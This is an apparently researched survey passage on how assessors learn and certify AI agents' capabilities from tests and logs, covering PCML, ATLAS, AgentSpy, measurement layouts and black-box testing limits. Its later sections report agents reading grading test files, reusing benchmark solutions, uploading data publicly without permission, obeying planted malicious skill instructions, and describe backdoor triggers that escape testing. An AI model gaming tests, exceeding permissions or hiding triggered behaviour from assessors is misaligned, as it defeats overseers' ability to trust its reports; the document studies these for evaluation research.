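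For four of the agents, the researchers also compared QACE with GLIB, a program that explores by setting its own goals. They used a cruder measure, the share of 3,500 test transitions for which one random prediction from the learned model was wrong. Even a perfect model scores badly on this measure, since for "pick-item" two independent draws from the true probabilities differ 46% of the time. QACE learned faster than GLIB on three agents and slightly slower on the warehouse robot. It needed at most 4% as many samples as the better-performing version of GLIB took to reach its best level.

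None of these agents was a neural network. They suited the method because four came from planning competitions, so a correct symbolic description existed, and the fifth used a planning system that supplied the predicate tests.

### Telling two results from two capabilities

QACE can't start without the capabilities' names. A 2023 workshop paper by Verma and colleagues removes this requirement by extracting candidate capabilities from recordings, as in the deterministic version. Chance makes the extraction harder. If Link attacks Ganon in two recordings, winning in one and dying in the other, the algorithm has to determine whether these are two results of one capability or two separate capabilities.

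Two changes with the same preconditions may still need to be listed separately. For example, a robot must be holding a cup either to throw it or to set it down gently, but a user would want these listed as different capabilities. The algorithm therefore has the agent repeat each recorded change several times, and merges two changes only if attempts at each sometimes produce the other. In the paper's sample description, Ganon dies with probability 0.7, Link dies with probability 0.2, and nothing changes with probability 0.1.

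The second half of this test seems unreliable when the outcome is a failure. To merge the two results of the fight, the assessor has to give the agent the goal of reaching a state in which Link is dead, and the agent has to pursue that goal by fighting Ganon. An agent that knew a surer way to lose would use that instead, and the algorithm would list "lose the game" as a separate capability.

In the test on the driver, whose true model the researchers knew, the algorithm found both capabilities whenever the initial recordings contained enough information.

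### Effects that depend on conditions

The descriptions so far give each capability one list of results, which applies whenever the preconditions hold. Many agents don't fit this form. For example, a robot asked to clean a room may do it easily if it is already there, but run out of charge on the way if it isn't. PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), a method from Bramblett and colleagues in December 2025, allows a capability to have different results under different conditions.

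In PCML, a capability has a name, an intent and a set of rules. The intent is the change that the agent tries to bring about, such as "room 1 is clean". Each rule has a condition, which can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not", and a list of results with probabilities. One rule in their example applies if the robot has its vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger:

| Probability | Result |
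|---|---|
| 0.50 | The room is clean and the robot has no charge |
| 0.25 | The room is clean and the robot is at the charger |
| 0.25 | The robot has no charge |

The robot cleans the room 75% of the time. Suppose it starts charged and away from the charger, and has to clean two rooms to which the same rule applies. The most likely result of the first attempt leaves it without charge, and if it is still away from the charger, it no longer meets the condition for cleaning the second room. Only the result in the second row, which has a 25% chance, leaves the first room clean and the robot ready to continue. The chance of cleaning both rooms is therefore 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, assuming that the robot always fails when it doesn't meet the condition. Multiplying the two success rates would give 0.75², or 56%, which is too high because the first attempt can use up the charge needed for the second.

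Zhang and colleagues had already warned against multiplying probabilities in this way. The product can also be too low, because an agent may reach the final state without passing through the intermediate one.

To find candidate intents, PCML first takes random actions in the simulator and records every fact that changes. It then adds the same change for other objects of the same type, so if one door opened, "open" becomes a candidate for every door. It adds more candidates as the tests reveal new changes. The experiments used only single-fact intents, so they didn't test whether an agent could achieve two facts at once.

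### A cautious description and a generous one

PCML keeps two models of the agent throughout. Both put two states in the same group if exactly the same set of results has occurred from each. The pessimistic model applies a group's rule only to states in that group, while the optimistic model also applies it to states that belong to no group.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key in a square room, and the vocabulary records only which quarter of the room it is in. The assessor has tested two of the quarters:

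| Start | Results so far | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | Sometimes gets the key, sometimes doesn't | As observed | As observed |
| South-west | Never gets the key | As observed | As observed |
| North-east | Not tested | No rule applies | Either rule may apply |
| South-east | Not tested | No rule applies | Either rule may apply |

The two models differ only in the untested quarters, so the next test should start there. When PCML finishes, it returns the pessimistic model, which is safer for a user.

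### Searching for an informative test

In a real problem the untested state may be many steps away, and the agent may not reach it reliably. PCML therefore searches for a policy (here, a rule for choosing which capability to request next) that is likely to lead to a difference between the models' predictions.

One way to compare two models is to calculate the probability that each gives to every final state, for each possible sequence of capabilities. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is measured by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one model gives the agent a 100% chance of getting the key and the other gives it a 60% chance, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

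There are far too many sequences to try them all, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches more often but occasionally returns to neglected ones. At each point it picks the capability c with the highest score:

```
score(s, c) = Q(s, c) + √2 · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )
```

Q(s, c) is the estimated usefulness of requesting c in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, c) is the number of times the search has tried c in s. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It has tried one capability 80 times, with an estimate of 0.5, and another five times, with an estimate of 0.3. Their scores are 0.84 and 1.66, so it tries the second next. In the experiments, PCML repeated this process 1,000 times for each query.

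Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E calculates the full probabilities, while PCML-S follows individual states drawn at random from those that both models allow. PCML-S stops at any state that only one model allows, because an agent that reached it would already have contradicted the other model.

The agent runs each query 25 times. PCML adds the results to its data and updates both models. It usually starts the next query from a state that the agent has just reached, favouring states it has seen less often. It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have revealed nothing new.

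### What the proofs guarantee

A model is sound with respect to a set of data if every change it allows appears in the data, and complete if it allows every change that does. The pessimistic model is both. The optimistic model is complete but not sound, because it also makes predictions about untested states. (The main text of the paper calls it sound, but the proof in the appendix establishes only completeness.)

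An assessor would want a stronger kind of soundness, in which the agent can produce every change the model allows. Bramblett and colleagues prove that once the two models coincide, they allow exactly the changes the agent can produce. The proof assumes that the vocabulary can express the agent's behaviour and that the tests have already produced every possible result from every state. With unlimited samples, the probabilities also converge.

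The requirement to have seen every result is hard to meet. If a capability fails 2% of the time, 25 runs from a given state have a 60% chance of including no failure. Both models could then wrongly describe it as always working there. A later theorem in the paper omits this requirement, but its proof assumes that the data are complete.

The proof about probabilities estimates them separately for each state, but a rule in the model gives one set of probabilities for all the states it covers. PCML groups states by which results occur, regardless of how often. If an agent gets the key in 90% of runs from one quarter of the room and 10% from another, both quarters fall under the same rule. After equal numbers of tests from each quarter, that rule would give a 50% chance of getting the key, which is wrong for both.

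### Agents that use foundation models

Unlike the earlier experiments, these included agents controlled by language models and by a model that interprets images. The researchers compared PCML with a version that requested capabilities at random:

| What controls the agent | Environment | PCML compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MiniGrid, a 7-by-7 grid with a key, locked doors and lava | Distance about 60% lower |
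| Llama 3.1 8B | SayCan, a simulated robot with four blocks and a cup | Distance about 20% lower |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Three blocks, shown as pictures | Faster at first, then no further improvement |
| A policy trained by reinforcement learning | Overcooked, a cooking game | Distance 60% lower |
| LAO*, a planner | Blocksworld with chance results | Random testing needed 19 times as many capability runs to match PCML |

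The distance is again the variational distance, estimated from 1,000 further test runs with each agent. The percentages measure PCML's improvement over random testing, not how close its predictions came to the agent's behaviour. The gain was small for SayCan because the robot behaved so unpredictably that even a well-chosen test revealed little. PCML did much better in an emergency-response problem called First Responders, where the agent could reach some states only through particular sequences.

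The descriptions that PCML learns include side effects as well as success rates. When GPT-4.1-mini had to move to the north-west quarter of the grid, it succeeded in 10% of runs. It also tended to pick up a key it didn't need and open a door that wasn't in its way. A test that scored only arrival would have missed these side effects, but PCML detected them because it compares every fact in the vocabulary before and after each attempt.

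The same agent fetched the blue key from the south-west quarter in 80% of runs that started in the north-west, but failed when it started in the south-west, close to the key. Most people would expect the opposite. An assessor who tested only the north-west start, which looks harder, would have concluded that the agent could fetch the key from anywhere.

The robot with Llama 3.1 8B put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts. In 40% it picked up the whole tower instead, and in others it knocked blocks over or took them apart. One cause was the program that locates objects in the camera image, which often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. The 6% success rate therefore describes the whole robot and shows little about how well the language model chooses actions.

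The planner always put block A on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B. This preference comes from how the planner breaks ties, but a reader of the description could easily mistake it for an inability to put A on B when C is clear. The assessor could check this case by making "A is on B" the intent. Bramblett and colleagues regard the general problem of telling preferences from real limits as open.

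Two choices make the descriptions less useful to an outsider. First, the descriptions name particular objects and places. The researchers tried replacing these with variables, as in "any key in any quarter", but the predictions became much worse because the MiniGrid agent could get the key from some quarters and not from others with the same layout. A description of this agent in one room therefore can't be carried over to another. Second, the researchers removed every rule under which the agent never achieved its intent before measuring accuracy. Those rules would show what the agent does when it is bound to fail, which may be what a safety assessor needs to know.

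### What a probability depends on

The 80% success rate for fetching the key, like the earlier rate for the locked door, depends on how often the trials start from each cell in the north-west quarter. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of runs from cells near the exit and 20% of runs from cells behind the lava. If four-fifths of the test runs start near the exit, the assessor records 80%. If four-fifths of the runs in actual use start behind the lava, the agent succeeds in only 35% of them overall. More test runs from the same mix of cells would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for this difference.

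The mix of situations in a test depends partly on the testing method. PCML usually starts each query from the state in which the previous one ended. If the robot tends to leave blocks close together, many of its later attempts begin with blocks that its camera system confuses. A user who sets the blocks out neatly may see a much higher success rate, even though the starting state has the same description in the vocabulary.

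Repeated runs can also make a figure look more certain than it is. All 25 runs of a PCML query start from the same detailed state, so 100 attempts at the first capability could come from only four starting positions. In the extreme case, where the agent always succeeds from some positions and always fails from others, the assessor has four independent observations instead of 100, and the margin around 70% is roughly 45 points instead of 9.

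As with the delivery robot's battery, the vocabulary may be missing a detail that matters. If the SayCan robot mostly fails when the blocks are less than a few centimetres apart, a new predicate for "close together" would replace one misleading rate with two better ones. If nobody can identify the missing detail, the assessor can at least publish the starting positions with the rate and retest using positions from the place where the agent will work. The number of tests needed to cover several such places depends on how much they differ, according to *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*.

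## What do logs and test scores say about language-model agents' capabilities?

PCML learned descriptions of language-model agents, but those agents acted in very small worlds, such as a 7-by-7 grid, for which the researchers had supplied every predicate. Many language-model agents now work on ordinary computers, where they run commands, edit files and visit websites. Nobody has a complete list of preconditions and effects for such an agent, and assessors mostly rely on logs and test scores instead.

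### Why preconditions and effects are hard to obtain

A computer's state includes every file, running program and login, and every website the agent can reach. No vocabulary covers all of this, and assessors don't agree on which parts matter. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vocabulary gap" between raw logs, which contain exact commands and pages of free text, and the categories a person would use to describe the same behaviour. The descriptions in an agent's skill library don't close this gap, because the agent wrote them to help it find its own code.

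Repeated tests are also expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. PCML runs each query 25 times, so 500 queries would cost about $23,000 at that price. The actual cost would depend heavily on the model, since input text for the most expensive model in their tests cost 150 times as much as for the cheapest.

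An assessor can restore a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, to exactly the same state before each run, but the outside world is harder to restore. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) started every run from the same saved machine. With one of their models, however, runs on 31 of 77 tasks contacted outside computers, which might respond differently the next day. Kapoor and colleagues found that the model can change too, because some companies replace the one behind an unchanged address without telling users.

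### A state machine learned from logs

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues developed ATLAS, a method that turns a collection of logs into a diagram of what an agent tends to do. They tried it on a security-testing agent whose task was to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The agent used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and attempted each of 12 machines 20 times, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

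A language model first reads all the logs for a machine and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses. A response category gives the value of the response and its subject, such as "discovery, file". The language model often gives the same kind of event several names, so it next merges categories with similar meanings. It then goes through each log again and replaces every step with a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the response.

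An algorithm called Alergia builds the diagram from these shortened logs. It arranges them in a tree, in which two logs share a branch until they first differ, and then merges points in the tree that have the same label and similar continuations. In the algorithm's original form, two points count as similar if, for every possible next event,

```
| f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂ |  <  √( ½ · ln(2/α) ) · ( 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂ )
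```

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many logs pass through each point, f₁ and f₂ are how many of those logs have the event next, and α sets how strict the comparison is. The algorithm repeats the comparison for the points that follow.

Suppose the agent in the locked room looks around before trying the door in ten logs, and then fetches the key in eight of them. In ten other logs, it tries the door first and then fetches the key in three. The two shares differ by 0.5, but with α = 0.05 the limit is 0.86, so Alergia treats the difference as random variation. If the later steps are also similar, it merges the two points and gives the agent a 55% probability of fetching the key in both cases. With 100 logs of each kind and the same shares, the limit would be 0.27 and the points would stay separate.

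The finished diagram is a Markov chain, a set of states joined by arrows labelled with probabilities. In the diagram for one simple practice machine, every logged attempt eventually succeeded. After finding the weakness, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases. In the rest, it kept looking around, although it already had the information it needed. The 30% is a rough estimate because there were only 20 logs per machine.

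The chain for another machine had 57 states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced it to seven by keeping only the shortest routes to success, which showed that the crucial step was reading a particular file.

They also used the chains to guide two smaller models on the same 12 machines, with five attempts per machine:

| Help from the chain | Ministral 8B, successes in 60 attempts | Ministral 14B, successes in 60 attempts |
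|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common successful steps | 1 | 7 |
| A short strategy written by a larger model | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide written by a larger model | 5 | 13 |
| One suggested step at a time | 17 | 23 |

The chains contain useful information about these machines. But the step-by-step version also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and no condition gave the smaller models advice taken directly from the raw logs. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the chain itself. The experiment also didn't test how well a chain predicts new attempts by the original agent, which is what an assessor would most want to know.

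Lopez-Miguel and colleagues warn that simplifying a chain can hide important steps. In one case, a file that mattered for success was partly hidden in a merged group of mostly exploratory states. They have yet to test whether people understand the diagrams or whether the method works outside security testing, and they expect difficulties with long logs and varied tasks.

At best, a chain lets an assessor predict what the agent will probably do next when it gets the same task on the same kind of machine. Each state combines an action with the computer's response, so the probabilities reflect both the agent's choices and the machine's behaviour. A change to the machine could alter both. A chain also has no information about results the agent never tried to achieve.

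### What an agent does besides the task

An agent's own log can leave out much of what happened. If the agent runs a script that opens ten files and contacts a website, the log may show only the command that started the script. AgentSpy therefore records the agent from outside, by running it in a virtual machine and logging network traffic and system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file). These records cover the agent and every program it starts. In one run, AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to a database of publications during what the agent's log showed as a single step.

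AgentSpy summarises each run by the commands it used, the files it opened and the outside computers, or hosts, it contacted. To compare two runs, it converts the counts of each type into shares and calculates

```
similarity = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)
```

where pₐ and p_b are an item's shares in the two runs. If one run divides its connections equally between two hosts and the other uses only the first, the similarity for hosts is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. AgentSpy averages the results for the three types. With GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 when one or two of the runs came from a very different task. A run that differs sharply from the others can show an assessor where to look.

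Bühler and colleagues gave 77 tasks to three models and ran each task three times. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers then inspected the records of these successful runs:

| What happened in at least one of the three runs | Combinations (of 88) |
|---|---|
| The agent used the network in a way the task had not requested | 8 |
| It explored the computer beyond what the task needed | 5 |
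| It read the test files that would grade its work | 6 |
| It ignored some or all of the skill files supplied for the task | 14 |
| It reused the benchmark's own solution | 2 |

Some combinations appear in more than one row. Every case of reading test files and reusing the solution came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A combination counted if the behaviour occurred in at least one of its three runs, so unrequested network use occurred in somewhere between 3% and 9% of the 264 runs.

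The two researchers' independent labels almost always matched, but other people might classify some actions differently. One task was to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The researchers counted a general web search as unrequested because the task had not specified one, but an employer might consider that search sensible.

The same task shows why ignored skill files matter. The supplied skill told the agent to look up each reference's DOI, a unique identifier for a publication. In one run, the agent instead searched for the titles of three references whose DOIs looked suspicious and found no exact matches. It correctly reported those three references as fabricated and passed all nine tests. But it might have missed a fabricated reference with a normal-looking DOI and the title of a real paper, so "the agent can find fabricated references" would be too broad.

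Other inspections have found more serious behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, or booked flights with the wrong credit card. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs.

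An assessor whose vocabulary covered only the tasks' goals would not have recorded these actions. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission to get a web address it could cite. If the vocabulary covers only whether the answer is correct and whether it cites a source, the description of this run shows only that a correct answer gained a citation. To record the upload, the assessor would have needed a predicate such as "the data is on a public website" before the run.

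Reading a file is even harder to capture by comparing states, because it usually leaves the file unchanged. If an agent opens the test files, the state descriptions before and after are identical, and iCaML would delete the second as a repeat. A description could include this behaviour only if the vocabulary had predicates about the agent's history, such as "the agent has opened the test files".

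Even with a complete record of events, an assessor needs rules for deciding which ones matter. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in skills and checked the records against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The agent carried out the instructions in 18 runs. The rules detected 14 of these, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. The four missed cases all involved a change inside the agent's permitted working folder that would cause harm only later.

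Inspecting logs can show an assessor which kinds of unwanted behaviour to expect in similar runs. Like a chain of behaviours, logs provide much less evidence about what an agent can't do.

### Inferring abilities from test results

To predict how an agent will do on a new task, an assessor needs to know why it passed or failed earlier ones. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, called measurement layouts. A measurement layout is a statistical model that connects the demands of each test item, such as how far away a reward is, with the agent's abilities, biases and general unreliability. An assessor can use the model to infer the agent's profile, meaning its level on each of these traits, from its pattern of passes and failures.

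Take an agent that has to fetch a key, and suppose this requires only memory and navigation. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, a simple layout is

```
P(success) = σ(memory − memory demand) · σ(navigation − navigation demand)
```

The two parts are multiplied because good navigation is no help to an agent that has forgotten where the key is. Suppose the assessor thinks two profiles equally likely, one with memory 5 and navigation 2, the other with memory 2 and navigation 5. These are their chances of success on three tests:

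| Test | Memory demand | Navigation demand | Better memory | Better navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key hidden for a long time, short route | 4 | 0 | 64% | 12% |
| Key in view, long route | 0 | 4 | 12% | 64% |
| Key hidden for a long time, long route | 4 | 4 | 9% | 9% |

If the agent fails the third test, the assessor learns nothing about which profile is right. If it passes the first and fails the second, that result has a probability of 0.64 × 0.88 = 0.56 under the first profile and 0.12 × 0.36 = 0.04 under the second. An assessor who considered the two profiles equally likely beforehand should be 93% confident that the agent fits the first, which has the better memory.

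The agent has passed one of these two tests, so a single success rate would predict a 50% chance of success on any new task. The layout predicts 51% for a task with memory demand 4 and navigation demand 1, but 15% if the demands are swapped. A real layout covers a continuous range of profiles and gives the uncertainty in each ability estimate.

Burden and colleagues first analysed 68 agents from a contest in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated 3D arena. Two of them each passed 54% of the tasks, but one had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 and visual ability of 0.92, while the other had 1.50 and 1.32. These estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between the two agents might not be real.

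The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks to test predictions. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the contest layout predicted results better than the overall success rate did. It was less useful for the strongest agents. As published, its formula can't predict more than about an 87% chance of success on any task, although several agents passed 99%.

In a second study, one team simulated 30 agents with known profiles, and another team tried to work out the profiles from the test results alone. The tests covered object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when out of sight. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly and was particularly good at identifying a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent.

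The layout failed to detect "fraudsters", simulated agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. Another simulated agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Because the layout had no entry for the type of task, its results wrongly indicated that this agent lacked the ability. As with a missing predicate, a layout can't account for a feature that nobody included.

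Profiles can also show that a high score on a test doesn't reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied layouts to a contest meant to measure cooperation between agents. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to do well in situations that didn't require cooperation. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular environments.

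### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied measurement layouts to six language models from Google and OpenAI. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash (also one of the six tested), rate each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the ratings didn't agree, and combined the remaining 16 into eight because many questions required several of them together.

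For each ability that a question requires, the margin is the model's level minus the demand. The chance of a correct answer is then

```
P(correct) = σ( α − ln( average of e^(−margin) ) )
```

where α is a constant that sets the general level of success. This average gives extra weight to weaknesses. If the margins are 3 and −1 and α is 0, the chance is 42%, whereas an ordinary average of the margins would give 73%.

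To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known profiles. The method recovered their relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. Overall levels were harder to recover because the formula gives the same predictions if every ability rises by 1 and α falls by 1, so test results can't distinguish a stronger agent from a higher α. The correlation for overall level was only 0.12 when each agent had its own α, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one.

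This difference matters when an assessor has to choose between agents. With separate constants, the method picked the more suitable of two agents for a work activity 53% of the time, little better than chance. With a shared constant, it was right 90% of the time. However, the simulated answers came from the same formula that the method used to infer the profiles, so the test shows only that the method works if real models behave as the formula assumes.

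The researchers then asked employees which abilities mattered for their work and used 410 responses to give each model a suitability score for each of 18 activities. The scores compare models but don't give the probability that a model will complete a task, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for every activity and Gemini 3 Flash second, so an employer who only wanted the best of the six models would have learned little more from the profiles than from one overall ranking.

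On average, the six models scored much higher on language than on planning or instrumental reasoning, which could help an employer decide which tasks to try first. But the questions were mostly text, and Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the software they would run with at work. A program that tracks objects for the model could make up for poor object permanence, just as a better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

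### When the score depends on what counts as success

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

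A more detailed profile doesn't remove this problem, because it also depends on which runs count as successes. If an agent finds an answer online and the assessor counts this as solving a hard planning problem, the layout will overestimate the agent's planning ability. It can also underestimate ability. One benchmark in Kapoor and colleagues' tests included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 declined to answer some questions even though it had found the right information. A layout would count these refusals as evidence of low ability.

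An assessor can make a capability less ambiguous by including the rules in the result being tested. "The agent repairs the program without opening the test files" and "the agent makes the tests pass by any means" are separate capabilities. If the agent copies the expected answers from the test files, the run fails the first and satisfies the second. The assessor therefore needs a record of which files the agent opened to tell whether a run that passes the tests also demonstrates the first capability.

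## What can a finite number of tests establish, and what access does it take?

An assessor who can see which files an agent opens might want to make any of three claims about it:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent can repair a program without opening the test files | One run in which it does so |
| It does so in at least 99% of runs under stated conditions | A random sample of runs under those conditions |
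| It never opens the test files | No finite number of clean runs is enough without further assumptions |

One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, although it may have been lucky. An agent that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, but few agents repair a program by accident. The assessor can also save the repair run for others to check.

### What 300 clean runs show

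Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without opening the test files. If it opened them in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general,

```
runs needed = ln(1/η) / ε
```

where ε is the rate to rule out and η is the accepted chance of missing it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies this formula to a rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,996 runs at 95% confidence and 4,606 at 99%. (This is Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University, not Verma's co-author.)

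If the agent opens the test files in one run, the assessor needs about 470 runs, instead of 300, to reach the same conclusion. Even a rate just under 1% can matter, because an agent that does 10,000 repairs a day would open the files about 100 times a day.

Like the success rates for fetching the key, the 1% limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If the agent opens the test files only when a program gives no error messages, and one test program in 1,000 gives none, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs include no such program.

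### Why failures don't add up to "cannot"

The same calculation applies when an agent fails a task in all 300 tests. Its success rate is probably below 1% under those conditions, but it may not be zero. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 97% chance of failing all 300 tests. If the task is harmful, someone may think it worth the effort to let the agent try 30,000 times, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

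*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examines two methods from Phuong and colleagues for estimating such low success rates more efficiently. One divides a task into subtasks, and the other uses human guidance as a stand-in for what the agent would do alone. Both give steadier estimates than counting successes, but the subtask method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, and the guidance method underestimated them on every task. An assessor who relied on either method to conclude that an agent cannot do a task would tend to miss a real ability.

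An agent may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

### Testing many environments

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a much larger family of tasks. A task consists of an input and a rule for judging the output. A family might contain all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers. Repeated runs of a task give a distribution of results, and a capability is any quantity that depends only on these distributions across the family. Examples are the failure rate in each environment, the highest of those rates, and the number of tasks the model gets wrong.

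A testing procedure succeeds if, for every model under consideration, its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure may choose each test based on earlier results.

Wu and colleagues first consider an assessor who wants to know the failure rate in each of m environments, such as m offices with different software. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to m/ε².

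The proof uses a model whose failure rate in each office is set by a separate coin toss to slightly above or slightly below 50%, so results from one office give no information about another. Within an office, the random error in an average of k runs shrinks only as 1/√k, so the assessor needs about 1/ε² runs to tell the two rates apart. With far fewer than m/ε² runs in total, at least one office gets too few, and the assessor can do little better than guess there. Looking only for the worst office doesn't help, because any of them could be the worst.

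Estimating a failure rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 runs per office by the usual calculation. Twenty offices would need about 7,700 runs, or about $14,000 at the $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid.

### How overlap reduces the cost

Suppose instead that every office gives the agent the same two kinds of file, short and long, in different proportions. The assessor can run one set of tests, half on short files and half on long ones, and weight the results for each office. In an office where 80% of files are short, each short result counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each long result 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If the agent fails on 10% of short files and 40% of long ones, the weighted average is

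```
0.5 × 1.6 × 10%  +  0.5 × 0.4 × 40%  =  16%
```

which is the correct failure rate for that office.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because some results count for more than others. The average squared weight measures this effect and is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36 here. Wu and colleagues prove that the assessor can estimate all m rates with a number of runs proportional to

```
(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²
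```

The quantity 1 + V, where V is called the χ²-radius, is the largest average squared weight among the environments under the mix of tests that makes this maximum as small as possible. If each office has between 20% and 80% short files, 1 + V is at most 1.36, however many offices there are. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of offices, so if δ is 5%, going from 20 offices to 2,000 less than doubles it.

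If the offices have nothing in common, a result from one office is useless for the others. Each office then gets 1/m of the tests, each with a weight of m, so the average squared weight is m and the saving disappears.

This method requires the assessor to know how common each kind of file is in each office, which may be hard to find out before the agent is in use. It also assumes that short files are equally difficult in every office. If one office's short files are scans and another's are spreadsheets, "short" is too coarse a category and the weighted rates will be wrong.

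### Why a few failures can escape any test

Some claims, such as "this program always adds correctly", are about every task in a family. Wu and colleagues prove that no black-box test can reliably count a model's errors if the errors could be in a small, unknown part of the family.

There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, pairs of 20-bit numbers. Suppose one program adds every pair correctly, and another is wrong on 1,001 consecutive pairs, starting at a random place in a numbered list of all the pairs. Until the assessor tries one of those 1,001 pairs, both programs give only correct answers, so the results don't show where to test next. With 270 million tests, the assessor has less than a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

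If every answer is correct, the assessor must estimate the same number of errors for both programs. One has no errors and the other has 1,001, so no estimate can be within 500 of both. Limiting the complexity of the model doesn't solve this, because the faulty program needs only two extra comparisons to check whether a pair is in the range it gets wrong.

How serious this is depends on the claim. A user who adds random numbers would get a wrong answer about once in a billion additions. Random testing can easily show that errors are rare, but it can't show that there are none. That matters if the bad stretch covers the numbers a particular user needs, or if an attacker knows where it is.

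### Hidden triggers

Srivastava studies models that behave badly only when an input contains a trigger. The main result assumes that:

- a trigger appears with probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in real use
- without a trigger, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model
- with a trigger, they always differ
- the assessor sees only inputs and outputs, and has no examples from real use.

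One of his illustrations is a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in tests. Suppose the car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. Snow falls on one test drive in 10,000 but on 20% of drives in use. After 1,000 test drives, there is a 90% chance that none has been snowy. If none has, the car has the same test record as one that never fails, even though its failure rate in use is 20%. Any estimate of the failure rate from that record is wrong by at least ten percentage points for one of the two cars.

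For m tests chosen at random, Srivastava proves that the expected error, for whichever model is harder to judge, is at least

```
(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m
```

where L is the difference between the failure rates with and without a trigger. In the example this gives 4.5 percentage points.

An assessor who suspects a problem with snow can test the car in snow. To rule out such shortcuts, Srivastava also considers triggers scattered at random among the possible inputs, so that every test has the same chance ε of hitting one, whichever input the assessor chooses. Real use then also contains few triggers on average, so with the same ε and 1,000 tests, the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points.

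Somebody can use cryptography to build triggers that are common in use but impossible for an assessor to find. The model recognises a trigger with a function that is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, and whoever supplies the inputs in real use has that key. The assessor must also be unable to compute the function forwards, because anyone who can do so can make a trigger. This describes a deliberate backdoor much better than an ordinary gap in testing, such as a lack of tests in snow. Srivastava accepts that the results concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical models contain hidden triggers.

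Srivastava also considers an assessor who has samples from real use and can inspect the model's internals with a probe, a program that detects whether a trigger is active. This avoids the problem of rare triggers, but the preprint's correction for the probe's mistakes appears to be wrong. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, 10% of inputs contain a trigger, and the model fails on exactly those inputs. The formula would estimate the failure rate on triggered inputs at about 56%, but the true rate is 100%. The number of samples he derives from the formula is therefore unreliable.

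### What assumptions can restore

These limits apply when an untested case could turn out either way. An assessor who can assume a link between tested and untested cases may need very few tests.

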